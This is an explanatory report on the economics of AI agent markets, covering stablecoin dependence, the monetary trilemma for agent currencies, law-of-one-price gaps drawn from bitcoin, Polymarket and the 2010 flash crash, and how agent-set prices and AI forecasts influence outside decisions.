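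Payments could also grow a lot while balances stayed small. An agent that buys USDC a second before it pays needs almost none in reserve. Trading agents are more likely to hold large balances, since they have to keep capital on hand. But their holdings would add to demand for Treasury bills only if the money had not already been in stablecoins or in a fund that buys the same bills.

If balances did become that large, they would affect more than yields. In *Stablecoins After GENIUS*, Liang and Neiman (2026) expect growth in stablecoins to lower the government's borrowing costs but make them more variable, since the government would rely more on short-term debt. They also see a risk that small businesses would find it harder to borrow.

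### Relying on one issuer

Keyrock found that 98.6% of the payments it counted were in USDC, and warns that agents' payments therefore depend on the reserves, legal standing and technology of one company, Circle. For now, Circle would barely be affected if every agent on x402 cashed out tomorrow, but all of those agents would be affected if USDC fell to 87 cents again, as it did in March 2023. A seller who charged one cent for a web page would then receive a token worth 0.87 cents, and an agent programmed to treat USDC as a dollar might not detect the drop. Circle could also stop agents from paying, because the GENIUS Act requires issuers to be able to freeze illicit tokens, according to National Law Review's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule*.

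The new reserve rules should make a repeat less likely, and holders will have a priority claim if an issuer goes bankrupt. Competition may also help. PYMNTS reports that a group of 21 global banks plans to launch a dollar stablecoin in the first half of 2027. But a second token protects an agent only if its sellers accept both, and each additional token adds a balance to fund and an issuer whose reserves someone has to check.

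## Can a separate currency for agents keep its own monetary policy?

A central bank influences interest rates in its currency, and an operator that issues an agent currency might want to do the same. But a country can't have a fixed exchange rate, free movement of money across its border and its own interest rate all at once. Economists call this standard result the trilemma, or the impossible trinity, and credit it to Robert Mundell and Marcus Fleming, who developed it in the early 1960s.

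Nobody seems to have applied the trilemma to a currency for AI agents. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) extends it to AI investment that flows between countries. *Euro must be agile, not just safe, to matter in the multi-moneyverse* (2026), an article from the central banking think tank OMFIF, discusses software agents but describes a different conflict, among Europe's control of its money, financial stability, and a digital euro that moves freely between systems. Applying the original trilemma to agent markets is therefore an inference from the economics of countries.

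### Why agents might need their own currency

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a separate currency could partly insulate the rest of the economy from fast trading among agents. It would also let an operator give every user the same starting budget, so that their agents could bid for shared compute and data on equal terms. They add that exchanging the currency for ordinary money would need regulation to preserve the insulation.

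An agent's main expense is running AI models, and the price of doing so changes, so $100 of USDC buys more work in some months than in others. *ClawCoin* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes a token whose dollar value follows an index of the prices that AI companies publish for using their models. Users buy tokens with USDC at the current index value and can later redeem them at the index value at that time. Agents could then quote prices in a unit that tracks their costs and compare one another's quotes directly. In the paper's own tests, on a simulator and a prototype, the amount of work agents could afford varied less with ClawCoin than with dollars.

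Much of that benefit seems to come from the index rather than the token. Agents could read a public index, quote prices in its units and pay in USDC. Li and colleagues object that this would require a trusted service to publish the index and keep the accounts. They argue for a token only where agents trust no common operator, but the example market has an operator.

Agents probably need some shared money. Imas and Krishnan gave each agent in a simulated market one good and the goal of getting another. With 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of barter attempts succeeded. A central planner helped slightly, and the agents never turned IOUs into money when they had the chance. When the researchers added money and an exchange with bids and offers, every agent reached its goal. But dollars would have worked as well as a special currency in this experiment. The strongest reason for a separate currency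 is to let an operator control borrowing costs, which it might want to lower when trade slows or raise when agents are speculating.

### Why the trilemma holds

An agent often has to buy compute before its customer pays, so it may want to borrow. If it borrows 100,000 credits and owes 102,000 a year later, the interest rate on credits is 2%. Most loans between agents would presumably last hours or days, but annual rates are easier to compare. The operator can lower the rate by creating credits and lending them at low interest, or raise it by taking credits out of circulation.

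Suppose dollars earn 4% a year, credits earn 2%, and everyone is sure that the exchange rate will stay at 100 credits to the dollar. A principal can borrow 100,000 credits, redeem them for $1,000 and lend the dollars. After a year she has $1,040. She buys 102,000 credits for $1,020, repays the loan and keeps $20. Other principals will do the same, and nobody will want to lend credits at 2%, so the rate on credits has to rise to 4%.

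If people expect credits to lose value, or worry that they might, lenders will want more than 4%. The general relationship is called interest parity:

*interest rate on credits ≈ interest rate on dollars + expected depreciation of credits + risk premium*

Expected depreciation is the percentage by which people expect credits to fall against the dollar. The risk premium is the extra return they demand for uncertainty about that fall. Without the premium, the exact relation is 1 + credit rate = (1 + dollar rate) × (credits per dollar expected in a year ÷ credits per dollar today).

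The trilemma follows from this equation. If nobody doubts the fixed exchange rate, or peg, the last two terms are zero. If people can also convert freely, they will trade until the two interest rates are equal. An operator that wants a different interest rate must either let the exchange rate move or stop those trades.

An operator is in a worse position if people doubt its peg. Suppose principals see a 5% chance that a dollar's worth of credits will be worth only 40 cents in a year. Their expected loss is 3%, so they will want a little over 7% to lend credits, even before any risk premium. The operator hoped its agents could borrow at less than the dollar rate, but they pay almost twice that rate.

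ClawCoin has no fixed dollar price, but a formula sets its exchange rate, so interest parity limits it in the same way. If everyone expected the index to fall by 10% over a year, lenders would want nearly 16% interest on ClawCoin loans to match 4% on dollar loans. If the index rises, the issuer owes more USDC for each token. Li and colleagues calculate that the issuer's reserves must either start well above the value of the tokens or grow about as fast as the index might.

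### Cheap credit in the example market

To make borrowing cheap, the operator of the example market creates another 300 million credits, officially worth $3 million, and lends them to agents at 2% while dollars earn 4%.

Some of the borrowers want compute, so they take their new credits straight to the operator's window to pay a data centre in dollars. Other holders redeem credits because they can earn more on dollars. Together they redeem 300 million credits:

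| Stage | Credits outstanding | Reserves | Reserves per dollar owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 billion | $4 million | 40 cents |
| After the new loans | 1.3 billion | $4 million | 31 cents |
| After $3 million of redemptions | 1 billion | $1 million | 10 cents |
| After another $1 million | 900 million | Nothing | Nothing |

The first $3 million of redemptions returns the supply of credits to its level before the operator started lending, so borrowing is no longer cheap. The operator has in effect swapped $3 million for loans that agents will repay in credits. Another $1 million of redemptions would end the peg, and 20 principals with average balances could redeem that much. They would probably hurry to do so, as in any run. Larger reserves would let the operator try this more times, but each attempt would cost it dollars and leave the interest rate where it started.

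Raising the interest rate doesn't work either. If the operator offers 6% on credits to discourage speculation, principals will bring in dollars to earn it. The operator has to issue 100 new credits for every dollar, so the supply of credits grows when the operator wanted to shrink it. The operator also pays 6% on money that earns 4% in its reserves.

Suppose the operator instead lets the exchange rate float. It no longer promises to redeem credits, so principals sell them to whoever will pay dollars, and the $4 million stays where it is. If buyers still value all credits together at $10 million, the extra 300 million credits push the exchange rate from 100 to 130 credits per dollar. The interest rate on credits can stay at 2%, provided people expect credits to recover by about 2% against the dollar over the year. For example, if they expect an exchange rate of 130 credits per dollar in a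 year, today's exchange rate has to be about 132.5.

A floating currency affects people outside the agent economy through its exchange rate. If the rate moves from 100 to 130 credits per dollar, the value of a principal's average balance falls from $50,000 to about $38,500. A $600 order for compute costs an agent 78,000 credits instead of 60,000, so data centres may sell less. Until agents raise their prices, an outside customer can buy a 100,000-credit program for $769 instead of $1,000, and human programmers face cheaper competition.

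The operator could also keep both the peg and the 2% rate by restricting conversion. If it paid out no more than $100,000 a month, its reserves would last at least 40 months. This would mostly hurt principals, who would have to wait for their money, and prices inside and outside the market could drift apart. The cap would also have to cover payments for compute, or principals could avoid it by having their agents buy compute and resell it for dollars. But agents that couldn't pay for compute would be unable to work, and the data centre would lose their business. ClawCoin has a similar cap, with a queue for anyone over the limit, although it is meant to slow a rush of redemptions.

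If the operator keeps credits pegged to the dollar and freely convertible, the Federal Reserve in effect sets the interest rate on credits. When dollar rates rise by a point, agents will pay about a point more to borrow credits, even if trade between agents is already slow.

### When agents can also pay in a stablecoin

A floating exchange rate should let the operator set its own interest rate. But the operator could lose this freedom if agents in its market also pay one another in USDC. *Cryptocurrencies, currency competition, and the impossible trinity* (Benigno, Schilling and Uhlig, 2022) models two countries, each with its own currency, and a global currency that people can use in both. It shows that if all three currencies are in use, the two countries must have the same interest rate, even though the exchange rate between their currencies floats.

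The simplest version of their argument leaves out uncertainty:

1. In each country, the national and global currencies are equally useful for payments. People will hold both only if neither is going to lose value against the other.
2. The price of the global currency is therefore constant in each national currency.
3. The exchange rate between the national currencies is the ratio of those two prices, so it must be constant too.
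4. By interest parity, the two interest rates are equal.

When there is uncertainty, the exchange rate can move, but its expected change, adjusted for risk, must be zero. Interest rates in the two currencies must still be equal.

In an agent market, credits and dollars would be the national currencies and USDC the global one. Suppose dollars earn 4%. If the operator sets a 2% rate on credits, interest parity requires people to expect credits to gain about 2% against the dollar. USDC gains nothing against the dollar, so agents prefer to hold and pay in credits and stop using USDC. If the operator sets the rate at 6%, people must expect credits to lose about 2%, and agents switch from credits to USDC. Both can circulate only if the operator matches the 4% dollar rate.

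The operator can therefore set its interest rate below the dollar rate without its currency falling out of use, but not above it. In the model, the rate also can't go below zero. A low rate requires people to believe that credits will gain value, which is hard if the operator keeps issuing more of them. A stablecoin that pays interest to its holders would lower the ceiling. If the issuer earned 4% on its reserves and passed on 3%, credits would have to gain 3% a year to compete, and the operator could set a rate of at most about 1%.

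These results depend on several assumptions:

- **Both currencies are equally useful.** Outside sellers that take payments from agents mostly want USDC, so credits might be less useful. If a dollar in USDC were twice as useful to agents as a dollar's worth of credits, both could circulate only if the rate on credits was about 2%. The limit is looser if each currency is better for some payments. Under one formula that Benigno and colleagues use, if an even mix is 2.5% more useful than the same sum in a single currency, the rate on credits can be anywhere between about 3.3% and 4.9%.
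- **People can borrow and lend freely in both currencies.** No agent currency has an established bond market, so a gap between interest rates could last because few people would be able to profit from it. The model still gives almost equal rates when people can't insure against every risk, but even then they must be able to trade safe bonds in both currencies.
- **Every currency is reliable.** The model doesn't include the risk of an issuer failing, and credits with 40 cents behind each dollar are clearly risky.

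The operator could also ban payments in USDC. The global currency would then not be used in its market, so the result wouldn't apply. But Benigno and colleagues warn central banks against relying on people's need for the national currency, because setting interest rates too far from those of other countries may encourage people to invent ways of paying without it. Agents may do this sooner than people. OMFIF argues that an agent can choose a currency for each payment and will tend to use the one most widely accepted by sellers. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how readily agents switch.

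OMFIF reports that officials at the European Central Bank have a similar worry about the euro, a much larger currency. They fear that widespread payment in dollar stablecoins would bring US monetary conditions into the euro area.

### Does floating give a country real independence?

Economists disagree about how much control over monetary policy a country gains from a floating exchange rate. Rey's *Dilemma not Trilemma* (2015) argues that, whatever its exchange rate regime, a country can have an independent monetary policy only if it manages capital flows, directly or indirectly. Capital flows, lending and asset prices rise and fall together across much of the world, partly because of US monetary policy. When a lot of money enters a country, credit becomes easier to get there, even if the central bank wants it tighter. Rey's later lecture, *International Channels of Transmission of Monetary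 Policy and the Mundellian Trilemma* (2016), presents evidence that changes in US policy affect financial conditions even in countries with large financial markets and central banks that target inflation.

Obstfeld (2015), in *Trilemmas and trade-offs*, agrees that a floating exchange rate doesn't protect a country from financial shocks, but argues that it still gives the central bank a useful choice. He finds that emerging economies without a peg have considerable control over short-term interest rates, while long-term rates move together across countries with or without a peg. He therefore thinks monetary policy works in these economies but is used for too many goals.

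Later evidence mostly supports Obstfeld's view that the exchange rate regime matters, and Rey's view that global financial shocks still strongly affect countries with floating currencies. *A Tie That Binds* (Obstfeld, Ostry and Qureshi, 2019) found that, in about 40 emerging economies from 1986 to 2013, these shocks had larger effects on credit, house prices and output in countries with fixed exchange rates. *Capital flows and exchange rates* (Cesa-Bianchi, Ferrero and Li, 2025) found that when US interest rates rise unexpectedly, a typical small economy with a floating currency exports less even though its currency weakens, because the financial damage outweighs the help to exporters.

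Korea illustrates both points. *Gone with the Wind* (Murakami, 2025) uses data from 1999 to 2019 to estimate the effects of an unexpected one-point rise in US rates. The won fell sharply, and so did growth in Korean exports and output. But Korean short-term rates went down while US rates went up, which could not have happened under a credible peg with free conversion. In Murakami's model, floating makes financial crises less frequent but doesn't prevent them.

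The answer may also depend on the size of the shock. ACAES's *Trilemma, Dilemma, or Amalgamation*, a blog post covering Indonesia and the Philippines from 2001 to 2024, reports that market interest rates moved in the direction of foreign pressure in at least 80% of the most extreme quarters, but in only 40–63% of the others. The cutoff for extreme quarters was chosen to make this difference as stark as possible, so the figures probably exaggerate it.

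A floating agent currency would probably be in a similar position to these countries, or a weaker one. Its operator could set the rate on short loans of credits. But if a rise in US rates led principals to pull money out of all kinds of risky investments, the operator couldn't stop them from selling credits too. Its agents would still need dollars for compute.

Rey also recommends limits on credit growth and on leverage (how much someone can borrow relative to what they own), which might suit an operator better than an interest rate. An operator can see every balance in its own market, so it could refuse a loan to an agent that already owes too much. But Obstfeld describes a second trilemma, in which a country can't combine financial stability, open capital markets and sole responsibility for its own financial rules. The operator would have the same problem if an agent borrowed USDC elsewhere.

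### When the trilemma doesn't apply

An operator that doesn't want to set its own interest rate gives up nothing by keeping a peg and free conversion. It can issue credits only in exchange for dollars, hold all those dollars in reserve, and leave interest rates to the Federal Reserve.

The trilemma also doesn't apply to budgets that nobody can transfer or cash in. Suppose a company gives each employee's agent 1,000 credits a week to bid for time on the company's computers. Credits can leave an agent's account only as a winning bid, so they have no exchange rate. If the company doubled every budget, bids would roughly double and the same agents would win. The company could also let agents spend next week's credits early at any interest rate, since nobody could earn dollars from the gap between that rate and the rate on dollars.

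The equal budgets that Tomašev and colleagues propose could work this way, but agents with such budgets can't pay one another. Li and colleagues complain that the accounts AI companies already offer have this restriction, so an agent can't transfer part of its prepaid usage to another agent that does some of the work. Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to make side payments. In one of their examples, an agent pays another to give up a holiday booking they both want. Once agents can pay each other, their principals can sell credits to each other for dollars, which gives the currency an exchange rate even if the operator doesn't want one.

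## Can prices inside and outside an agent market stay apart?

Two prices for the same thing can stay apart as long as nobody can make money by buying at one and selling at the other. Around the start of 2018, bitcoin cost up to 40% more in Korea than in the United States for several days, probably because traders couldn't easily get their money out of Korea. An agent market whose operator limits conversion could develop similar gaps. Nobody seems to have measured such gaps in agent markets yet, so the evidence comes from crypto exchanges, betting markets and stock markets, where people and ordinary trading software trade.

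### The law of one price

According to the law of one price, identical goods should cost the same everywhere after adjusting for exchange rates. In the realistic version, a price gap between two markets can't last long if it is larger than the cost of buying the good in one, moving it and selling it in the other. Smaller gaps can last, because traders would lose money by closing them.

In the example market, suppose a GPU-hour (the use of one AI chip for an hour) costs $2.00 from an outside data centre and 260 credits, or $2.60, from agents that resell it inside. Bringing an outside hour into the agent market costs another $0.25, say for security checks and for connecting the chip to the market's systems. A trader who rents an hour outside and resells it inside spends $2.25, receives $2.60 and keeps $0.35. As other traders copy her, the extra supply lowers the inside price until, at 225 credits,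 there is no profit left. The outside price barely moves because the example market is small. If the two markets were of similar size, the outside price would rise noticeably.

Now suppose the operator charges a 20% fee for turning credits into dollars. The trader's 260 credits become $2.08, so she loses 17 cents on each hour. She won't make a profit until the inside price passes 281 credits, so the original gap of 60 cents can last indefinitely. Agents can't avoid the high price by renting directly from the data centre, because they would pay the same fee to turn their credits into dollars.

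The fee matters only when prices are higher inside. If GPU-hours were cheaper inside, a trader could buy credits without paying the fee, rent an hour with them and resell it outside for $2.00. This is profitable whenever the inside price is below 175 credits. The inside price can therefore stay anywhere between 175 and 225 credits without the fee, or between 175 and 281 with it.

Some traders can avoid the fee because they don't need dollars from the operator. A trader whose agent has to pay for software testing anyway can spend all 260 credits on that. She could also buy a program with them and sell it outside for dollars, without converting any credits through the operator. A conversion fee therefore works best when other goods are also hard to move in or out of the market.

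Free conversion keeps prices closer together, but it can drain the operator's reserves. If traders sold 10,000 GPU-hours inside the agent market at 240 credits each and converted the credits to dollars, the reserves would fall by $24,000.

### Why traders leave some gaps open

Even when a trade looks profitable, traders need money to start it, have to wait to get that money back, and might lose some of it. Economists call these obstacles the limits of arbitrage. They add to the gap that can persist, as the GPU-hour shows:

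| What the trader faces, besides the $0.25 moving cost | Inside price at which the trade breaks even |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 225 credits |
| A two-month wait for dollars, when she could earn 10% a year elsewhere | 229 credits |
| A 10% chance that the operator will pay only 40 cents on the dollar | 239 credits |
| A 20% conversion fee | 281 credits |
| All three | 304 credits |

The wait adds only 4 credits to the price, but it greatly reduces how much a trader can bring in. With $100,000, she can bring in about 44,000 GPU-hours and then has to stop for two months. If the operator paid out the same day, she could bring in that many every day. When few traders have money to spare, a price gap can stay open long after closing it becomes profitable.

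### Bitcoin in Korea

*Trading and Arbitrage in Cryptocurrency Markets* (Makarov and Schoar, 2019) studied prices on 34 exchanges in 19 countries, mostly from January 2017 to February 2018. Bitcoin is a good test of the law of one price because bitcoins are identical and can be sent across borders in about an hour. Price gaps between exchanges in the same country typically averaged no more than 1%, but gaps between countries were far larger. From December 2017 to early February 2018, bitcoin cost an average of over 15% more in Korea than in the United States. The average gap with the US was about 10% for Japan and 3% for Europe.

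Trading fees can't explain this, because Makarov and Schoar estimate that a large trader's total costs were no more than 0.75%. A trader who bought bitcoin in the US and sold it in Korea received won, which was hard to move out of the country. Korean residents and companies that wanted to move out more than $50,000 a year had to explain why to the authorities, who sometimes refused. Korean exchanges also didn't let traders sell borrowed bitcoin (short selling), which would have allowed them to lock in the high price before their own coins arrived.

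Exchange rates between cryptocurrencies support this explanation. While bitcoin cost over 20% more in Korea, the price of ether (the second most traded cryptocurrency) in bitcoin differed from the US price by only about 3%. Someone who swaps ether for bitcoin doesn't have to take won out of the country. Price gaps also moved together more closely between countries that both had strict capital controls.

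Capital controls may not be the whole explanation, since large financial institutions could apparently get around them. Makarov and Schoar conclude that too little money was available for arbitrage. They estimate that traders missed at least $2 billion of potential profit in those three months. Price gaps within the US and Europe widened at the same time, perhaps because traders had moved their money to the bigger opportunities in Asia. If so, a large gap between prices inside and outside an agent market could also widen price gaps in markets that have nothing to do with agents.

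Korea resembled the example market with its conversion fee. Traders could easily bring bitcoin into Korea but had trouble taking the proceeds out, so its price there could rise far above the price outside. Outside the US and Europe, bitcoin almost never cost less than it did in the US.

These data are from early 2018, when the market was young. Makarov and Schoar expected capital controls to matter less if traders used digital dollars instead of national currencies. Agents on x402 already pay in USDC, a digital dollar, so a standardised good sold there probably can't cost much more than it does elsewhere. A market with its own credits is more likely to develop a price gap like Korea's.

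### One-way conversion on Polymarket

Polymarket is a prediction market where people use USDC to bet on future events. Its software instantly converts certain combinations of bets into equivalent ones but doesn't convert them back, so we can compare prices with and without easy conversion inside a single market.

Suppose exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win an election. For each candidate, traders can buy a YES share, which pays $1 if the candidate wins, or a NO share, which pays $1 if the candidate loses. A NO share on A and a NO share on B together pay $2 if C wins and $1 otherwise, the same as $1 in cash plus a YES share on C. Polymarket's converter lets a trader immediately exchange the two NO shares for the dollar and the YES share.

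If the NO shares cost 55 and 60 cents and the YES share sells for 20 cents, the trader spends $1.15 and gets $1.20. She has her money back within seconds and can repeat the trade. If YES shares on all three candidates instead cost 95 cents in total, she is again certain to make 5 cents, because one of the shares will pay $1. But the software can't convert these shares into cash, so she has to wait for the election.

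Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, reconstructed offers to buy and sell during sampled hours in April and May 2026. After allowing for fees, they found 2,098 cases of prices out of line in the direction that traders couldn't convert, and only 36 in the direction they could. The convertible cases also seemed to end sooner, after a median of 8 seconds instead of 16. But the difference in duration is much weaker evidence than the difference in number, because the researchers could measure the exact length of only five convertible cases and left out many cases that lasted more than 50 minutes.

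Using transaction records mostly from before 2026, Gebele and colleagues estimate that traders earned $1.086 million through the converter and about $32,000 by collecting complete sets of shares to hold until the event was decided. Traders earned most where mispricing was rarest because the converter let them reuse their money immediately, which made even very small gaps worth trading on. Their trading probably kept the gaps small. The median profit per conversion fell from about $1 in mid-2024 to 8 cents in early 2026, as more traders joined.

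This comparison doesn't prove that the converter caused the difference. On Polymarket's older trading system, which had no converter, mispricing was about equally common in both directions. That is consistent with the converter being the cause, but the older markets also differed in size and design.

The profit estimates depend heavily on what counts as arbitrage. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) estimated arbitrage profits of $40 million on Polymarket in the year to April 2025. Gebele and colleagues estimated $291,424 for the same period. Saguillo and colleagues grouped a trader's purchases over about half an hour and included sets that lacked some unlikely outcomes. Gebele and colleagues counted purchases only if the trader made a conversion within about ten seconds of them or bought a complete set within ten minutes. They also excluded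 trades that exploited a mismatch between the prices of YES and NO shares on a single outcome.

Gebele and colleagues also built a prototype that converts in the missing direction, using a little more computation. The operator of an agent market would have similar choices. For example, if its software instantly exchanged prepaid GPU-hours for credits at a data centre's current price, the price of GPU-hours inside the market would stay close to the price outside, though the prices of other goods could still drift apart.

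### The same bet at two prices

Traders can't convert a contract on one prediction market into a contract on another, so those who find a price gap usually have to wait for the event to profit from it. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) compared over 100,000 events on ten platforms from 2018 to August 2025. About 6% of the events were listed on more than one platform at the same time. Where prices could be compared, they typically differed by 2–4% after trading costs, even in the busiest markets.

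They write the law of one price as a range. A YES share on one platform and a NO share on the other together pay $1 whatever happens, so if *d* is the total cost of trading on both platforms, the cheaper such pair should satisfy:

*1 − d ≤ price of YES on one platform + price of NO on the other ≤ 1 + d*

If the pair costs 97 cents including fees, the trader makes 3 cents, a return of about 3%. That is an excellent return if the event is a month away, but if it is a year away, the trader would earn more by lending dollars at 4%. So a gap of a few cents on a distant event can persist even when everyone knows about it.

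The 2024 US presidential election was the most heavily traded event in Gebele and Matthes's data. Its prices on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi differed by about 3 cents on average after costs, and sometimes by 7 cents. Polymarket paid out when major news networks named the winner, while Kalshi waited for the inauguration. Regulation also gave the platforms partly different customers. Gebele and Matthes argue that these obstacles kept the prices apart, rather than different beliefs about who would win.

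Goods in an agent market may be harder to compare than bets. Suppose an agent reviews code for $5 and a human programmer charges $50. The agent's review may be worse, or the customer may have nobody to hold responsible if it misses a security flaw. These are different services, so a trader can't profit just by buying one and selling it as the other. The human programmer might still lower her price after seeing what agents charge, but arbitrage wouldn't force her to.

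### How arbitrage carries a shock

The trades that close price gaps can also spread a crash. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered. The US futures and securities regulators investigated it in a joint staff report, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Its account, which FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises, runs as follows:

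1. At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager's program began selling E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Standing offers to buy the futures had already fallen from $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.
2. Fast trading firms and arbitrageurs bought many of the contracts.
3. To profit from the gap, the arbitrageurs sold shares, or units of SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the index.
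4. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., the futures fell by about 3%. The arbitrageurs' sales pushed SPY down by about 3% as well.

Anyone selling SPY at 2:44 p.m. got a lower price because of a large sale in a market they might never have used. Arbitrageurs bought the cheaper asset and sold the more expensive one, as the law of one price requires, so the price drop could spread between the markets without any mistake on their part.

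Stopping arbitrage can make a crash worse, though. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, reports that prices for the same shares differed unusually widely between exchanges seconds before the steepest falls. Arbitrage lets someone who sells a lot on one exchange indirectly reach buyers on all of them. Without it, the seller has only the buyers on that exchange, and the price has to fall further to attract them. According to an article on INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's website, the first stocks to show these gaps were also the first to crash.

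In the full paper, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Bart Yueshen call their evidence only "suggestive". Traders who feared a crash might have stopped arbitrage and withdrawn their offers to buy at the same time. In that case, the gaps would have been an early sign of the crash without causing it.

Arbitrage therefore tends to make a fall smaller where it starts and larger elsewhere. Suppose a wave of selling would lower prices in an isolated agent market by 10%. If arbitrage links the agent market to an outside market that can absorb nine times as much selling for the same fall in price, prices will fall by roughly 1% in both. The agents' principals then lose much less, but people in the outside market lose money too.

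Trading costs stop small shocks from spreading in this way. If the inside price of a GPU-hour in the example market fell from 200 credits to 180, nobody could profit by renting it inside and reselling it outside, so the outside price wouldn't change. If it fell to 150, traders would resell the hours outside, and data centres there would face cheaper competition.

### Would AI traders close the gaps?

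AI agents could close price gaps that exist because nobody has noticed them. They could read thousands of listings and recognise when two sellers are offering the same thing in different words. They would have less effect on gaps that result from fees, delays or the risk that an operator won't pay. On Polymarket, traders already convert shares within seconds of buying them, presumably with software, so faster agents would compete for a few cents at a time.

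Agents could also do damage by wrongly treating different goods as equivalent. Gebele and Matthes used language models to match events across platforms, and report that false matches fell below 2% after the final check. But the models and a human reviewer wrongly matched two bets on the highest temperature in New York. Kalshi's bet used a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's used one at LaGuardia Airport. A trader who bought YES on one platform and NO on the other would have expected a guaranteed profit, but could have lost both bets.

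Saguillo and colleagues had a much higher error rate on a harder task, finding bets on Polymarket that were logically linked but not identical. For the 2024 US election, a language model and an automatic check flagged 374 pairs of markets as suitable for arbitrage. A manual review confirmed only 13. Some errors came from confusing the popular vote with the electoral college, or the Senate with the House. The researchers used a fairly small open model that is now old, and current models would probably do better.

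A trader who wrongly treats two goods as identical buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, which pulls their prices together when they should differ. If a single agent does this, better-informed traders can profit by trading against it, and its principal will eventually notice the losses. But many agents may run on the same model and make the same mistake at once. Such errors don't cancel out, as with the shopping mistakes Hadfield and Koh describe. Better-informed traders might not have enough money to correct the prices, or might have to wait months for the event that proves them right.

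Agents may also withdraw when other traders most need them. A London School of Economics blog post reports that in the flash crash, fast automated traders didn't take on large risky holdings relative to the amount others were trying to sell. They tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before prices fell. These programs were much simpler than AI agents, but an agent instructed to limit its principal's losses would have the same reason to stop buying in a crash. If many agents had the same instructions, price gaps that they usually closed within seconds could suddenly widen.

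## Do prices set by agents change prices elsewhere without any trade between them?

People can react to a price without trading at it, so prices set by agents can affect prices elsewhere if outsiders see them and believe they contain information. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for a working agent market. But researchers have recently tested two things it depends on: how well AI systems forecast and whether markets of AI traders arrive at sensible prices.

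### How trading puts information into a price

Price discovery is the process by which trading combines scattered information into a price. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that market prices combine knowledge that no single person has.

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gives a small example, which he also ran with AI traders. A contract pays £1 if a company's profits beat a target, which happens if sales were good in at least two of three countries. Each of three agents privately learns whether sales were good or bad in one country, and both results are equally likely. In fact, sales were good in all three.

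1. The first agent learns that sales in its country were good. Three of the four possible results for the other two countries would now make the contract pay, so the agent buys until the price is 75p.
2. The second agent can work out that the first would have stopped at 25p if its news had been bad. Its own news is good too, which makes two countries, so it buys until the price is almost £1.
3. The third agent has nothing to add and leaves the price alone.

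Anyone who looks at the price now knows that the company did well, without having seen a sales figure or made a trade.

### How far should an outsider move?

Suppose agents in the example market trade a contract that pays out if a GPU-hour costs more than $2.50 outside that market at the end of the year. A software firm that buys outside the agents' market thinks there is a 30% chance of this. It would lock in today's price of $2.00 if it thought the chance was above 50%. The agents' contract trades well above half its payout, which suggests that a price above $2.50 is likely.

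How much the firm should change its mind depends on the agents' record. By Bayes' rule:

*new odds = old odds × (how often the agents' price pointed to a rise when one followed ÷ how often it did so when none followed)*

The firm's old odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If the agents' price has pointed the right way 80% of the time in both cases, the firm multiplies its odds by 80 ÷ 20 = 4. This gives new odds of 1.71, a 63% chance, so the firm should lock in the price. If the agents' price has been right only 55% of the time, the chance rises to just 34%, and the firm should carry on as before. If it has been right 95% of the time, the chance rises to 89%.

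A new agent market has no track record, so the firm would have to guess how reliable it is. The calculation also assumes that the agents know something the firm doesn't. If the agents relied on news reports the firm has already read, the firm would be counting the same news twice.

### From prices to decisions

If the firm locks in its compute, the agents' price has changed a decision outside their market. If many firms do the same, data centres will sell out sooner and the price of a GPU-hour will rise, so the agents' forecast may come true partly because people believed it. Galanis, citing a 2012 review by Philip Bond, Alex Edmans and Itay Goldstein, notes that managers, investors and regulators learn from prices and act on them, so less informative prices lead to worse decisions.

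Sometimes a price becomes less informative because people react to it. Suppose agents trade a contract that pays $1 if the operator of the example market fails, and a regulator promises to rescue the operator whenever the contract costs more than 50 cents. Traders who expect the rescue to work won't pay that much, so the price never rises high enough to warn the regulator.

Decisions also need conditional forecasts, which most markets don't provide. For example, a manager considering a price cut wants to know what sales would be if she made it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts think AI systems are still worse than top human forecasters at such questions.

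Some traders already act on AI forecasts, though they get them from companies that sell forecasts, not from agent markets. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says that customers use its forecasts in trading decisions and that this is probably having a small impact on markets. He has a commercial interest in this claim and gives no figure for the impact.

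The information share, which the economist Joel Hasbrouck introduced in 1995, is the standard measure of which of two markets leads. It applies when both markets price the same thing, so their prices may differ briefly but always come back together. A statistical model estimates how much an unexpected price movement in each market permanently changes their common price. A market's information share is the fraction of the variance in these permanent changes that comes from its own unexpected movements.

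Suppose a 1-cent surprise in the agents' price of a GPU-hour permanently moves the common price by 0.2 cents, while a 1-cent surprise in the outside market moves it by 0.8 cents. If surprises in the two markets are unrelated and equally large on average, the agents' information share is 0.2² ÷ (0.2² + 0.8²), or about 6%.

When both prices move at almost the same moment, this method gives only a range for the share. A high share doesn't prove that outsiders are reading the agents' price, since agents may simply react faster to the same news. The method also needs something to hold the two prices together, usually arbitrage, and nothing links the price of a $5 review by an agent to that of a $50 review by a human. An operator could test this case by showing its prices to a random half of outside programmers and comparing what the two halves charge afterwards.

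### How good are AI forecasters?

On standard tests, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between several systems and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In the institute's earlier *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model was still clearly behind, with an average squared error of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

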